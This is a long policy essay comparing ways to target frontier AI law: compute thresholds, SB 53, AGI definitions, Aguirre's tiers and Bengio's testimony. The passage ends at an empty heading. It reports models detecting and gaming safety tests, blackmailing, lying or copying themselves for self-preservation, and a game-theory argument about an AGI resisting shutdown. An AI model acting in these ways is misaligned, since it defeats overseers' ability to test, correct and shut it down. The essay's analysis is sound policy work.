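# Should Frontier AI Law Target Future General-Purpose AI or Today's Models?

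## What is frontier AI regulation, and which systems can it be aimed at?

Frontier AI regulation is the part of AI law that covers the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. It aims to prevent large-scale, severe harm from AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. It is a small part of AI law. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became law, on subjects including deepfakes, biased decision software, and rogue AI systems. While many AI laws apply to a particular use, such as a hiring decision or a campaign advertisement, a frontier law applies to the development of the model itself, often before anyone outside the company has used it. Its drafters therefore have to define which models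 it covers, even though models change faster than statutes.

### The terms

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The main kind is the large language model, which developers train on an enormous quantity of text, including computer code, to predict the next "token" (a word or part of a word). Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, note that this simple exercise produces surprisingly broad abilities. They also thought the term "large language model" was already going out of date, because several leading models could handle images too.

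Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The most important figures in current law are 10^25 and 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues estimated that the computing alone for 10^26 operations would cost close to 100 million dollars or more. Legislators like the measure because a developer plans its compute in advance and can tell before training whether a law will apply, and because more compute has generally meant a more capable model.

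"Frontier model" has at least three meanings, and people switch between them. In ordinary use, the frontier is the state of the art. Sexton counted seven frontier models in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, though any such list changes with the next release. Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Several US laws define it as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. These definitions do not cover the same models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put only three models above 10^26 as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. None of them is on Sexton's May list. Some of that mismatch may arise because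 companies seldom publish their compute, which limits what outsiders can estimate.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though researchers agree on no single definition. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds people across most of those tasks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order borrows its definition from an existing section of the US Code, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition would include a spam filter, so a call to ban superintelligence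 makes sense only if the word has its older meaning. Representative Ted Lieu has predicted that Congress will reserve the word for frontier models that reach or approach that older standard.

### The 2023 proposal and what followed

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued for treating frontier models separately. The 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, three companies that the proposal would have regulated. Being listed did not commit an author to every claim. Their proposed rules would cover frontier models, which they defined as models that could have dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone had yet shown that they did. They said that no model then in use appeared to have capabilities that severe, so the proposal was aimed at systems that nobody had built yet.

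They would act on a "could" because a regulator who waits for proof may get it too late, partly because abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as compute grows, but a particular skill, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can improve suddenly. Nobody can test for every task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For example, they found that telling a model to reason step by step improves its answers. Some researchers reply that the sudden jumps result from how skills are measured, since progress that looks abrupt when answers are marked right or wrong looks gradual when partial credit is given. Anderljung and colleagues do not think this settles the matter, because whether an answer is right is often what counts in practice, and nobody knows beforehand which gradual measure would have predicted the jump.

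Safeguards on a released model are also unreliable, because users find prompts that get around them and a developer cannot guard against an ability it has not discovered. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one was vastly cheaper, so far more people could misuse such a model than could make one. Models also spread, as when Meta gave researchers restricted access to LLaMA in February 2023 and users posted its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on several websites within a week.

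If this is right, rules for particular sectors such as policing or critical infrastructure apply too late, and regulation has to cover development itself. Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration and reporting requirements so that officials can see what developers are doing, a process for setting safety standards, and a means of enforcement, possibly including licensing. None of the definitions of frontier AI they considered seemed "fully satisfying" to them, and some of the authors would have preferred one that left out danger and covered any development aimed at new and broad capabilities. They also acknowledged that the scheme depends on frontier models staying expensive. If millions of people could afford to train one, they thought it might make more sense to regulate use and build up defenses.

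Legislation since then has mostly been more modest. In 2023, by CSIS's account, OpenAI openly advocated licensing, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the compute threshold that most state bills still use as their reference point. The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Lighter laws based on disclosure have passed: California's SB 53 in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 by mid-2026. In July 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed the FRONTIER Act, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By 4 December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The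 strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious federal proposals, none of which is law: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which they consider the strongest.

### The four parts of a frontier law

A frontier AI law has four parts: a trigger that determines whom it covers, the duties it imposes, the date those duties start, and a way to change the trigger later. SB 53 has all four and is short enough to serve as an example.

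AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or begun to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

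Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Large developers choose their own thresholds for when a capability becomes dangerous, but they must write them down and keep to them. They must also send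 the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

These duties also appear outside California. CSIS finds that all nine frameworks it compares share the core duties of writing and publishing a safety framework and assessing and reducing risks. The frameworks differ in which models and risks they cover, which is one reason the choice of target deserves close attention.

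According to the National Law Review, the bill takes effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after Newsom signed it, with some provisions following a year later.

The fourth part is the weakest in SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions to keep up with the frontier, but it cannot change them itself. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, that power was among the things removed to address opponents' concerns. Changing the threshold in California therefore requires a new act. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Office can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

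### Three possible targets

Lawmakers can aim at models that already exist. The clearest recent example is an export control directive, not a statute. According to CSIS, the US government issued it on 12 June 2026, and it blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Officials who act this way know what they are regulating, but an order that names two models does not cover their successors.

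Frontier AI rules can target whichever systems are most advanced at the time. SB 53 provides for a yearly review, with the stated goal of keeping the term "frontier model" applicable to models at the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues describe rules that would themselves track the frontier. A compute threshold could fall by formula as training methods become more efficient, or a rule could apply only to models more capable than those already shown to be safe. Someone would have to keep working out where the frontier is, and the capability-based rule would also require judging, before training, how capable a new model will be.

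Regulation can also target a defined future system, whenever it arrives. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, Giella reports. He also asked for a pause on advanced AI, a much nearer target. Because nobody has built superintelligence, banning it would not stop any product now on sale. The ban's value depends on whether a regulator or a court could recognize such a system in time.

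A fixed compute threshold covers different kinds of systems over time, even if nobody amends the law. When Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations in 2023, that was perhaps more than any developer had ever used, so a rule at that level would have applied to future models. By May 2026, it covered a few existing ones. Sexton cites a projection that 239 models will exceed the threshold by 2030, and many of those will presumably be far behind the state of the art.

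Some parts of a law can target present AI while others target future AI. The SAFE AI Act draft would apply to companies that are building frontier models now. As Hashim and colleagues describe the text, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, could require those companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research, which no company has yet achieved. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

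The answer also depends on what models can already do, and by December 2026 they could do some of what had counted as a future capability in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues had listed unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities among possible future dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, according to CSIS. In the first week of December the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sexton noted in May that models were working as agents that operate software tools by themselves, and that AI had written nearly all the code of two leading agent products. Fully automated AI research and superintelligence in the older sense had still not arrived, although Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr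 Wang, was warning that superintelligence would come soon.

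## Should the law aim at artificial general intelligence or at today's strongest models?

People who agree that general-purpose AI could cause a catastrophe still disagree about which systems a law should cover. Some would save the strictest rules for AGI and superintelligence. Others would regulate today's strongest models, regulate how people use AI regardless of the model, or write a single law whose coverage changes with the technology. Few people hold only one of these views. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has urged Canada's parliament to regulate current models and has also signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. But the views rest on different premises, some of which have held up better over time than others.

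### Aim at AGI

Proponents of aiming the law at AGI argue that the gravest dangers come from systems that can act on their own, in many fields, at least as well as human experts. They regard AI systems without that combination as tools, which supply most of the benefits people want from AI. Society knows how to govern dangerous tools, they argue, and heavy duties on them would sacrifice many benefits while preventing little harm. They conclude that the law should concentrate on systems that have the full combination.

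The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) develops this argument in the most detail in *Keep the Future Human*. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He describes AGI as combining autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A self-driving car has autonomy but lacks generality, while a chatbot that only answers questions may have generality and intelligence but lacks autonomy. "Full" AGI would have all three at or above the level of the best human experts, so it could do original research or run a company without help.

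Aguirre would first require companies to report the compute behind any model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second in operation. Governments would cap the total compute behind any model's output at 10^27 FLOP, more than any developer had used when he wrote, and its operating speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. His figures suggest a rough rationale for the speed limit. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 model spent 10^21 to 10^22 operations on each puzzle in a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, and that a competent person solves such a puzzle in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching that person's speed would take about 10^20 operations per second, so the cap would limit a system that reasoned as o3 did to roughly human speed.

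Aguirre expects the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but concedes that they are too blunt to prevent AGI, since compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. For AGI he relies on liability. A company that built a system with all three properties would pay for the harm it caused even if no one could prove negligence, and in some cases executives would face personal criminal liability. The company could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre thinks legislators could enact these liability rules quickly, while a new agency worked out a licensing system with stricter tiers for more capable models.

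Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, start from the same worry about autonomy but make a much stranger proposal. If an AGI pursues goals that people do not share, people will want to switch it off or reprogram it, because it uses up resources and produces nothing they value. The AI then has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to act first, and so on. Their model treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threats of punishment cannot deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be switched off would not help either, because people cannot credibly promise to honor it.

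Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, would instead let AGIs make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits over wrongful harm. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing time. Each side would gain more from the prospect of many such trades than from an attack that ended them. Salib and Goldstein take seriously the objection that a hostile AI could use these rights to grow rich and powerful, but reply that an AI with property has something to lose, so penalties could start to deter it. They add that people might keep a comparative advantage even after AI surpassed them at everything, because a very productive AI would gain by leaving lower-value work to humans. Their argument depends heavily on this last step, but comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than not trading. To keep the peace, trading must also be better for the AI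 than taking what people have.

In early 2026, Aguirre told Canadian MPs that legal responsibility should rest with users, developers and deployers, and "never with AI systems themselves". His testimony is in *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* on openparliament.ca, an unofficial site that republishes parliamentary transcripts.

The most prominent campaign for a law aimed at future AI is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its more than 71,000 signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the signatories range from Hinton, a pioneer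 of neural networks, to the political strategist Steve Bannon. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a US poll that the institute released with the statement. Of the respondents, 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized the results by saying that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which is more than those answers show.

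The Statement has no provisions for existing models. But a prohibition on *development* has to apply before the prohibited system exists, and a company may not know which training run will produce it. Aguirre warns against building a system first and deciding afterwards whether it is safe, because by then the developer will feel enormous pressure to use it and others may steal it. If that warning is right, officials need to examine the models that come just before the prohibited system.

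This may be why so few people would leave present models alone. Wen Zheng comes closest to doing so in an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, calling the threat from ChatGPT "overblown" and treating AGI as the real danger. Salib and Goldstein call laws against misusing current AI welcome but insufficient. Aguirre writes that powerful general systems already exist and that governments must manage them. He and Tegmark also asked Canadian MPs to require independent safety tests before companies sell AI products, and Tegmark wanted something like quick clinical trials for children's chatbots. They reserve prohibition for superintelligence.

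### Aim at today's strongest models

Bengio's testimony starts from the models companies are building now. In February 2024 he appeared before a House of Commons committee studying Bill C-27, a privacy and AI bill that never became law. In his opening statement, which openparliament.ca reproduces, he warned of major harms to society "even before AGI is reached". He asked MPs to think of AI as a trajectory instead of a static thing. On this view, new dangers will first appear in the strongest general-purpose models, which a regulator can examine. If AGI arrives by degrees, there may never be an obvious day for a separate AGI law to take effect.

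Bengio proposed a registry through which developers of systems above some level of capability would tell the government about their safety and security measures. Officials would use this information to set conditions for future permits. Developers would have to register a system and demonstrate its safety before finishing its training. By March 2026, Bengio could point to existing laws and codes. In the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), he recommends the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 as templates, and adds that a regulator should be able to tell a company to stop.

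One of his predictions somewhat supports the idea that danger increases gradually. In 2024, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he named disinformation as the nearest threat and AI-assisted cyberattacks as the next, perhaps a year or two later. A little over two years after he spoke, Anthropic restricted Mythos, its vulnerability-finding model. Although finding flaws is not the same as breaking through a country's defenses, a serious cyber capability had appeared in a general-purpose model without any agreement that AGI had arrived.

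Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP from Nova Scotia, worried that rules for general-purpose AI would go too far. A company in his district was training AI to tell a scallop from a surf clam, which did not seem to need a national regulator. Bengio replied that most businesses want specialized systems, and that stricter oversight of general systems would encourage developers to make more of the specialized kind. His reply addresses the scallop case, because a shellfish classifier is not a general-purpose model. It is less helpful to a company whose product needs a general model, because the oversight would lead to higher prices or later releases.

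Testing existing models is also less useful than it was. Bengio told the senators that, according to several companies, the most advanced models appear to recognize tests and act to pass them. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the same university, told MPs that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Both points count against a law that accepts a passed test as proof of safety. They count at least as much against waiting for AGI, because a more capable system would presumably be better at recognizing tests, and regulators would have had no practice with weaker systems.

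Aguirre has a different complaint, that laws aimed at current models may impose duties too light for what comes later. He faults the EU AI Act for covering general-purpose models without treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. Bengio largely agrees about superintelligence. He told the senators that it would be the most dangerous AI, and that nobody should build a system smart enough to evade human control. They disagree mostly about where a law should begin.

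### Would AGI differ in kind or in degree?

A separate law for AGI makes most sense if AGI would differ in kind from the models that precede it. If it would only be a more advanced version of them, there is no clear point at which a law aimed at AGI alone should begin to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) offers a way to check which is the case, because it sorts systems by how many of Aguirre's three properties they have to a high degree.

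| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Official approval of a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Formal verification of controllability and other specifications |
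| 4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Prohibition until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same prohibition |

In February 2025 the institute put o3 in tier 2, as a general and intelligent model. It defined strong autonomy as the ability to perform many-step tasks, or take complex real-world actions, without significant human oversight, and named GPT-4 as a model that lacked it. Read literally, the definition seems to cover Mythos and the software agents of spring 2026, which would move them to tier 3. Their developers would then need a mathematical proof that the system would never resist a shutdown. Tegmark told MPs in early 2026 that nobody knew how to make safety guarantees for the products then on sale.

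Aguirre published his essay a month after the tiers, and his definition of full AGI is much more demanding. It requires a system to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. The same agents probably do not meet it. A legislature that aimed its law at AGI could therefore regulate models that companies already have, or no existing model, depending on which of the two definitions it copied. Aguirre also warns that the categories in his table of AI types are points on "continuous spectra".

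Experiments suggest that traits Salib and Goldstein expect of a misaligned AGI, such as resisting shutdown, already exist in weaker forms in today's models. Bengio described experiments in which models were willing to blackmail, lie or hack computers to preserve themselves, and said that AI could already copy itself to another machine and run there. In the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), from later that March, he added that companies and academics had reported deceptive and self-preserving behavior across all the top models. These experiments do not establish how often a deployed model would do the same.

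Tegmark offered MPs looser evidence. He said that more than a million AI agents had been writing to one another on Moltbook, including about how they should perhaps get rid of humans. Posting without supervision is a form of autonomy, but a message about getting rid of humans does not show that the agent had that goal or could have acted on it.

A better argument for a difference in kind concerns effects more than properties. Aguirre expects a critical threshold when AI systems become as competent as human researchers at AI research, because they could then improve themselves very quickly. Even if abilities rose smoothly up to that point, the consequences could change abruptly. The evidence from 2026 does not rule this out, since no company had fully automated its AI research by December. Bengio told the House committee that, on current trends, AI would reach human level on many tests of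 reasoning and planning in about five years, though experts' estimates run from two years to twenty. He expected many of the risks much earlier.

These points favor starting with existing models. The properties that are supposed to distinguish AGI have been appearing in them one at a time. A law could still include a special rule for automated AI research, which would apply to that activity whether or not the system doing it counts as AGI.

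### Aim at uses and present harms

Some critics think that regulating models at all is a mistake. *How should AI be regulated?*, an essay from a newsletter on computing and society, collects their arguments. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher with stakes in several AI start-ups, compares a model to an electric motor. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so he would regulate those products, not the motor. He thinks making the motor's manufacturer liable for the bomb would discourage useful inventions too. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model. They expect a model's safeguards to hinder legitimate users while serious criminals get around them.

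A related argument concerns people whom AI is already harming. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, told a Canadian House of Commons committee in 2024 that many of these harms fall on groups. If a hiring system is biased, a rejected applicant can rarely tell whether the bias cost them the job, though the pattern across a group may be plain. A law like SB 53, which targets catastrophes, would not cover this kind of harm. At the House hearing in March 2026, the law professor Michael Geist asked for a modern privacy law and a transparency act for AI companies, and warned against legislating in a hurry. Colin Bennett, a political scientist, wanted mandatory risk assessments for high-risk systems and a way for people to challenge automated decisions.

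Most of this is compatible with a frontier law, since a biased hiring tool and an engineered pandemic call for different remedies. The two approaches conflict when someone proposes to regulate applications *instead* of models. Ng's comparison works best when a company builds a product around a model for one purpose. But many people use a general chatbot directly, and can switch between using it as a tutor, a programmer or a companion from one message to the next. Bengio told the senators that emotional attachment to chatbots, which can lead vulnerable people to harm themselves, arose from regular use and that nobody had foreseen it a year earlier. A regulator working from a fixed list of dangerous applications would probably have missed it.

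Other dangers arise before an application exists. A thief can copy an unreleased model's weights, and the developer can use the model internally, so Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training ended. Rules about use are also weakest against people who intend to break the law. When an MP doubted that Bill C-27 would stop scammers, Bengio answered that it would make legitimate Canadian companies prevent criminals from using their systems, though he conceded that criminals could still use systems from other countries.

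Narayanan and Kapoor have a point about safeguards, and a law that relied on a model's refusals would be fragile. Their point is a much weaker objection to duties to secure the weights or report on internal use, which bind the developer and do not depend on how the model responds to a request.

### Aim at a moving frontier

At the Senate hearing, Senator Sharon Burey took "frontier AI" to mean superintelligence, and Bengio explained that the frontier keeps moving. A law could move with it by always covering the strongest models. The case for such a law is that danger tends to rise with capability, nobody can say how fast capability will grow, and if companies do build AGI, it will probably be one of their frontier models. The law would therefore cover AGI from its first day, even if nobody recognized it as AGI. Anderljung and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2023, and Bengio's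 registry, with requirements that officials could tighten later, has much the same structure.

This seems the best of the four as a rule about coverage, because it does not depend on settling what AGI is. But a purely relative frontier drops models as rivals overtake them, and a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is no less dangerous after two years. It may be more dangerous if it has become cheap to run. A law can address this by keeping a model covered for as long as it has certain dangerous abilities, even after rivals overtake it.

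Someone also has to update the cutoff for which models the law covers. Perkins told the 2024 hearing that Parliament takes five to ten years to return to a subject, but also that he did not want to give the department a "blank cheque". Legislators who share both concerns have to decide whether they would rather accept slow updates or give the department broad discretion.

People who want to prohibit superintelligence will object that a law whose threshold rises as companies build stronger models never requires them to stop. Krueger asked MPs for immediate international action to slow or pause AI development. The objection is fair against a law that only requires companies to publish and report, and a stronger law would need stricter duties for more powerful models. Bengio would bar deployment when a company cannot give strong scientific assurance that its system is safe, while the institute's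 tiers end in a compute cap. Aguirre doubts that such a cap would last, citing a study which found that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, a developer could match a 10^27 FLOP model with a tenth of the compute in about two and a half years.

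## Can a law define artificial general intelligence?

A law that bans superintelligence, or saves its heaviest duties for AGI, has to define its target, whereas a law that follows the moving frontier can avoid defining AGI. Officials have to be able to apply the definition before a system does any harm, and developers have to be able to tell whether it covers their project. In the United States, clarity is partly a constitutional matter, because courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give fair warning. The definition also should not bring a company under a ban because of a harmless feature, or exempt it because its system lacks an irrelevant skill.

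Most definitions of AGI were written for purposes other than lawmaking. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a sample of them, and they differ widely. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines AGI as a flexible, general intelligence about as resourceful and reliable as a human one. Another definition requires an AI that performs every human cognitive skill better than the smartest people. A system could meet Marcus's definition years before it met the other, and neither definition includes a test for whether a system meets it.

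### Levels instead of a finishing line

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which Google DeepMind researchers first posted in November 2023 as *Levels of AGI*, is the best-known early attempt to define AGI in measurable terms. It rates a system's performance against people's and separately classifies the system as narrow or general. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an "emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. To count as competent AGI, a system has to reach the 50th percentile on *most* tasks. AlphaGo is a virtuoso but narrow, because it plays only the board game Go. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that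 the general systems of about 2024 had only reached "emerging" on this scale.

Parts of this would suit a statute. A legislature can choose the percentile. The levels depend on what a system can do, not on how it works, so a new training method would not make the law obsolete. They also don't require a system to be deployed, so an unreleased model can still have a level.

However, somebody would have to choose the tasks, recruit the skilled adults and test them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a newer framework that builds on the levels, finds that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. A prosecutor could hardly prove that a system was at the 50th percentile on most tasks if nobody had measured the percentiles. The levels also divide systems into narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026),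 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize this all-or-nothing treatment of generality and propose five degrees of it. A law that copied the original levels would draw a sharp line between systems that differ only gradually.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include Bengio, Tegmark and Marcus, came closer to a usable test. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10 percent of the total score, and counts a system that scores 100 percent as an AGI.

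| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
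| Total | 27% | 57% |

The models scored zero on storing memories, which was tested with tasks such as recalling the name of someone the system met the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this failure perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Developers partly compensate by feeding a model huge amounts of text with each request, but that is expensive and does not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

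The scores stop at GPT-5. The leading models of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, all appeared later, so the 57 percent does not show how close current models are to AGI.

The profile is a very informative description of what models can and cannot do, but it has several problems as a legal trigger, some of which Hendrycks and colleagues point out. They specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and let anyone grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but it also means that two honest graders can reach different totals. That is a problem if the total decides whether a company has broken the law.

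The weights matter even more. Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. Counting only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 90 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades rival definitions of AGI on how well they could settle a dispute, gives this one mixed marks because its proponents cannot revise the underlying psychology to suit themselves but can still choose how to adapt the human tests to machines, weight the abilities and combine the results. The definition also leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when somebody prompts it, which is a large gap for a law about autonomous systems.

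A legal definition based on this score would also be easy to escape. Keeping a musical beat and judging simple musical patterns are worth 1 percent each, so a system that failed at both could score at most 98 percent and would not count as an AGI. A developer could keep a system's score at or below 90 percent by leaving out hearing, however well the system wrote software or planned experiments. A legislature could set the line at 80 percent, but that would be a political choice about risk, which the score does not measure. Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to measure human-level ability, and having the abilities of a well-educated adult does not usually make someone a threat to public safety.

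### The Hawley-Blumenthal definition

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence by three characteristics. A system qualifies if it has all three or could easily be modified to have them. First, it can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, pursuing broad objectives. Second, it can match or exceed "human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". Third, it has the potential to change its own functions in ways that could get around human control, posing unprecedented risks to humanity.

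The bill's definition of superintelligence is closer to what most researchers call AGI, because a system only has to *match* people. The bill also does not specify which people. The threshold is roughly Morris and colleagues' "competent" level if they are typical skilled adults, and somewhere near "virtuoso" if they are top experts. Nor does the bill specify how many hours count as a long stretch of autonomous work, so METR, OpenAI and others could measure those hours but would have no legal threshold to compare them with.

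The part about easy modification is well drafted, because without it a company could remove a system's memory or access to tools, sell what remained, and leave customers to restore what was missing. But a system needs all three characteristics to meet the definition, so a company's lawyers would only have to dispute one. They would probably choose the last, because experts disagree most about whether a system could escape control.

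These weaknesses matter less because the bill's main duties do not depend on this definition. Its testing program at the Department of Energy would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials would use the definition of superintelligence to decide what to monitor and plan for. A vague definition seems reasonable for that purpose, because officials can investigate whether systems are approaching a loosely described condition, though a court would struggle to punish someone for reaching it.

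### Banning the outcome

Some campaigners want to define the forbidden system by what it might do, for example as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, objects that such a rule "cannot trigger until after the damage is done", when nobody would be left to enforce it. Ordinary law can use fuzzy categories because society survives the resulting mistakes. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is terrible for the people involved but does not threaten civilization.

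The lawyer also expects companies to exploit any vagueness. Multinationals already comply with the letter of tax law while avoiding perhaps 80 percent of the tax it was meant to collect. A ban on AGI that companies could avoid to the same extent would be worthless. The prohibitions in the EU AI Act would be a poor model for such a ban, because by the lawyer's account they stop companies from selling or deploying certain systems but not from building them, and rely mainly on fines.

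The essay offers nuclear treaties as a better model. They restrict what inspectors can measure, rather than banning whatever weapons might end humanity. Their thresholds include 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The lawyer wants equally clear thresholds for AI, based on abilities such as copying itself, deceiving people or seizing resources.

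The objection is plainly right about statutes, but it is a little unfair to a definition that says a system *could* cause extinction, because that wording can apply before anyone dies. It would be hard to prove that a system meets the definition, since nobody can run the test and experts would testify on both sides.

Campaigners can fairly reply that they do not have to draft statutes. Supporters of the 1994 US assault weapons ban used a simple phrase, while the act itself listed particular models, features and magazines holding more than ten rounds. "Ban superintelligence" could work in the same way. But a legislator persuaded by the slogan will soon need to know what the bill should prohibit, and "anything that could kill everyone" is too vague to tell them. The gun ban also shows that precision is not enough, because some of the listed features had more to do with how a rifle looked than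 with how deadly it was, and powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

A Tokyo reader of the essay suggested a different way to deal with avoidance. In this reader's experience, Japan's tax authority keeps some lines deliberately ambiguous and punishes companies that violate the spirit of a rule. It publishes answers to companies' questions but does not let companies use those answers as loopholes. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would need unusual competence and public trust, and the reader acknowledges the risk of corruption and instability. In the United States, criminal penalties for violating the spirit of a rule would also invite the constitutional challenge about fair warning.

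### A treaty that does not depend on its definition

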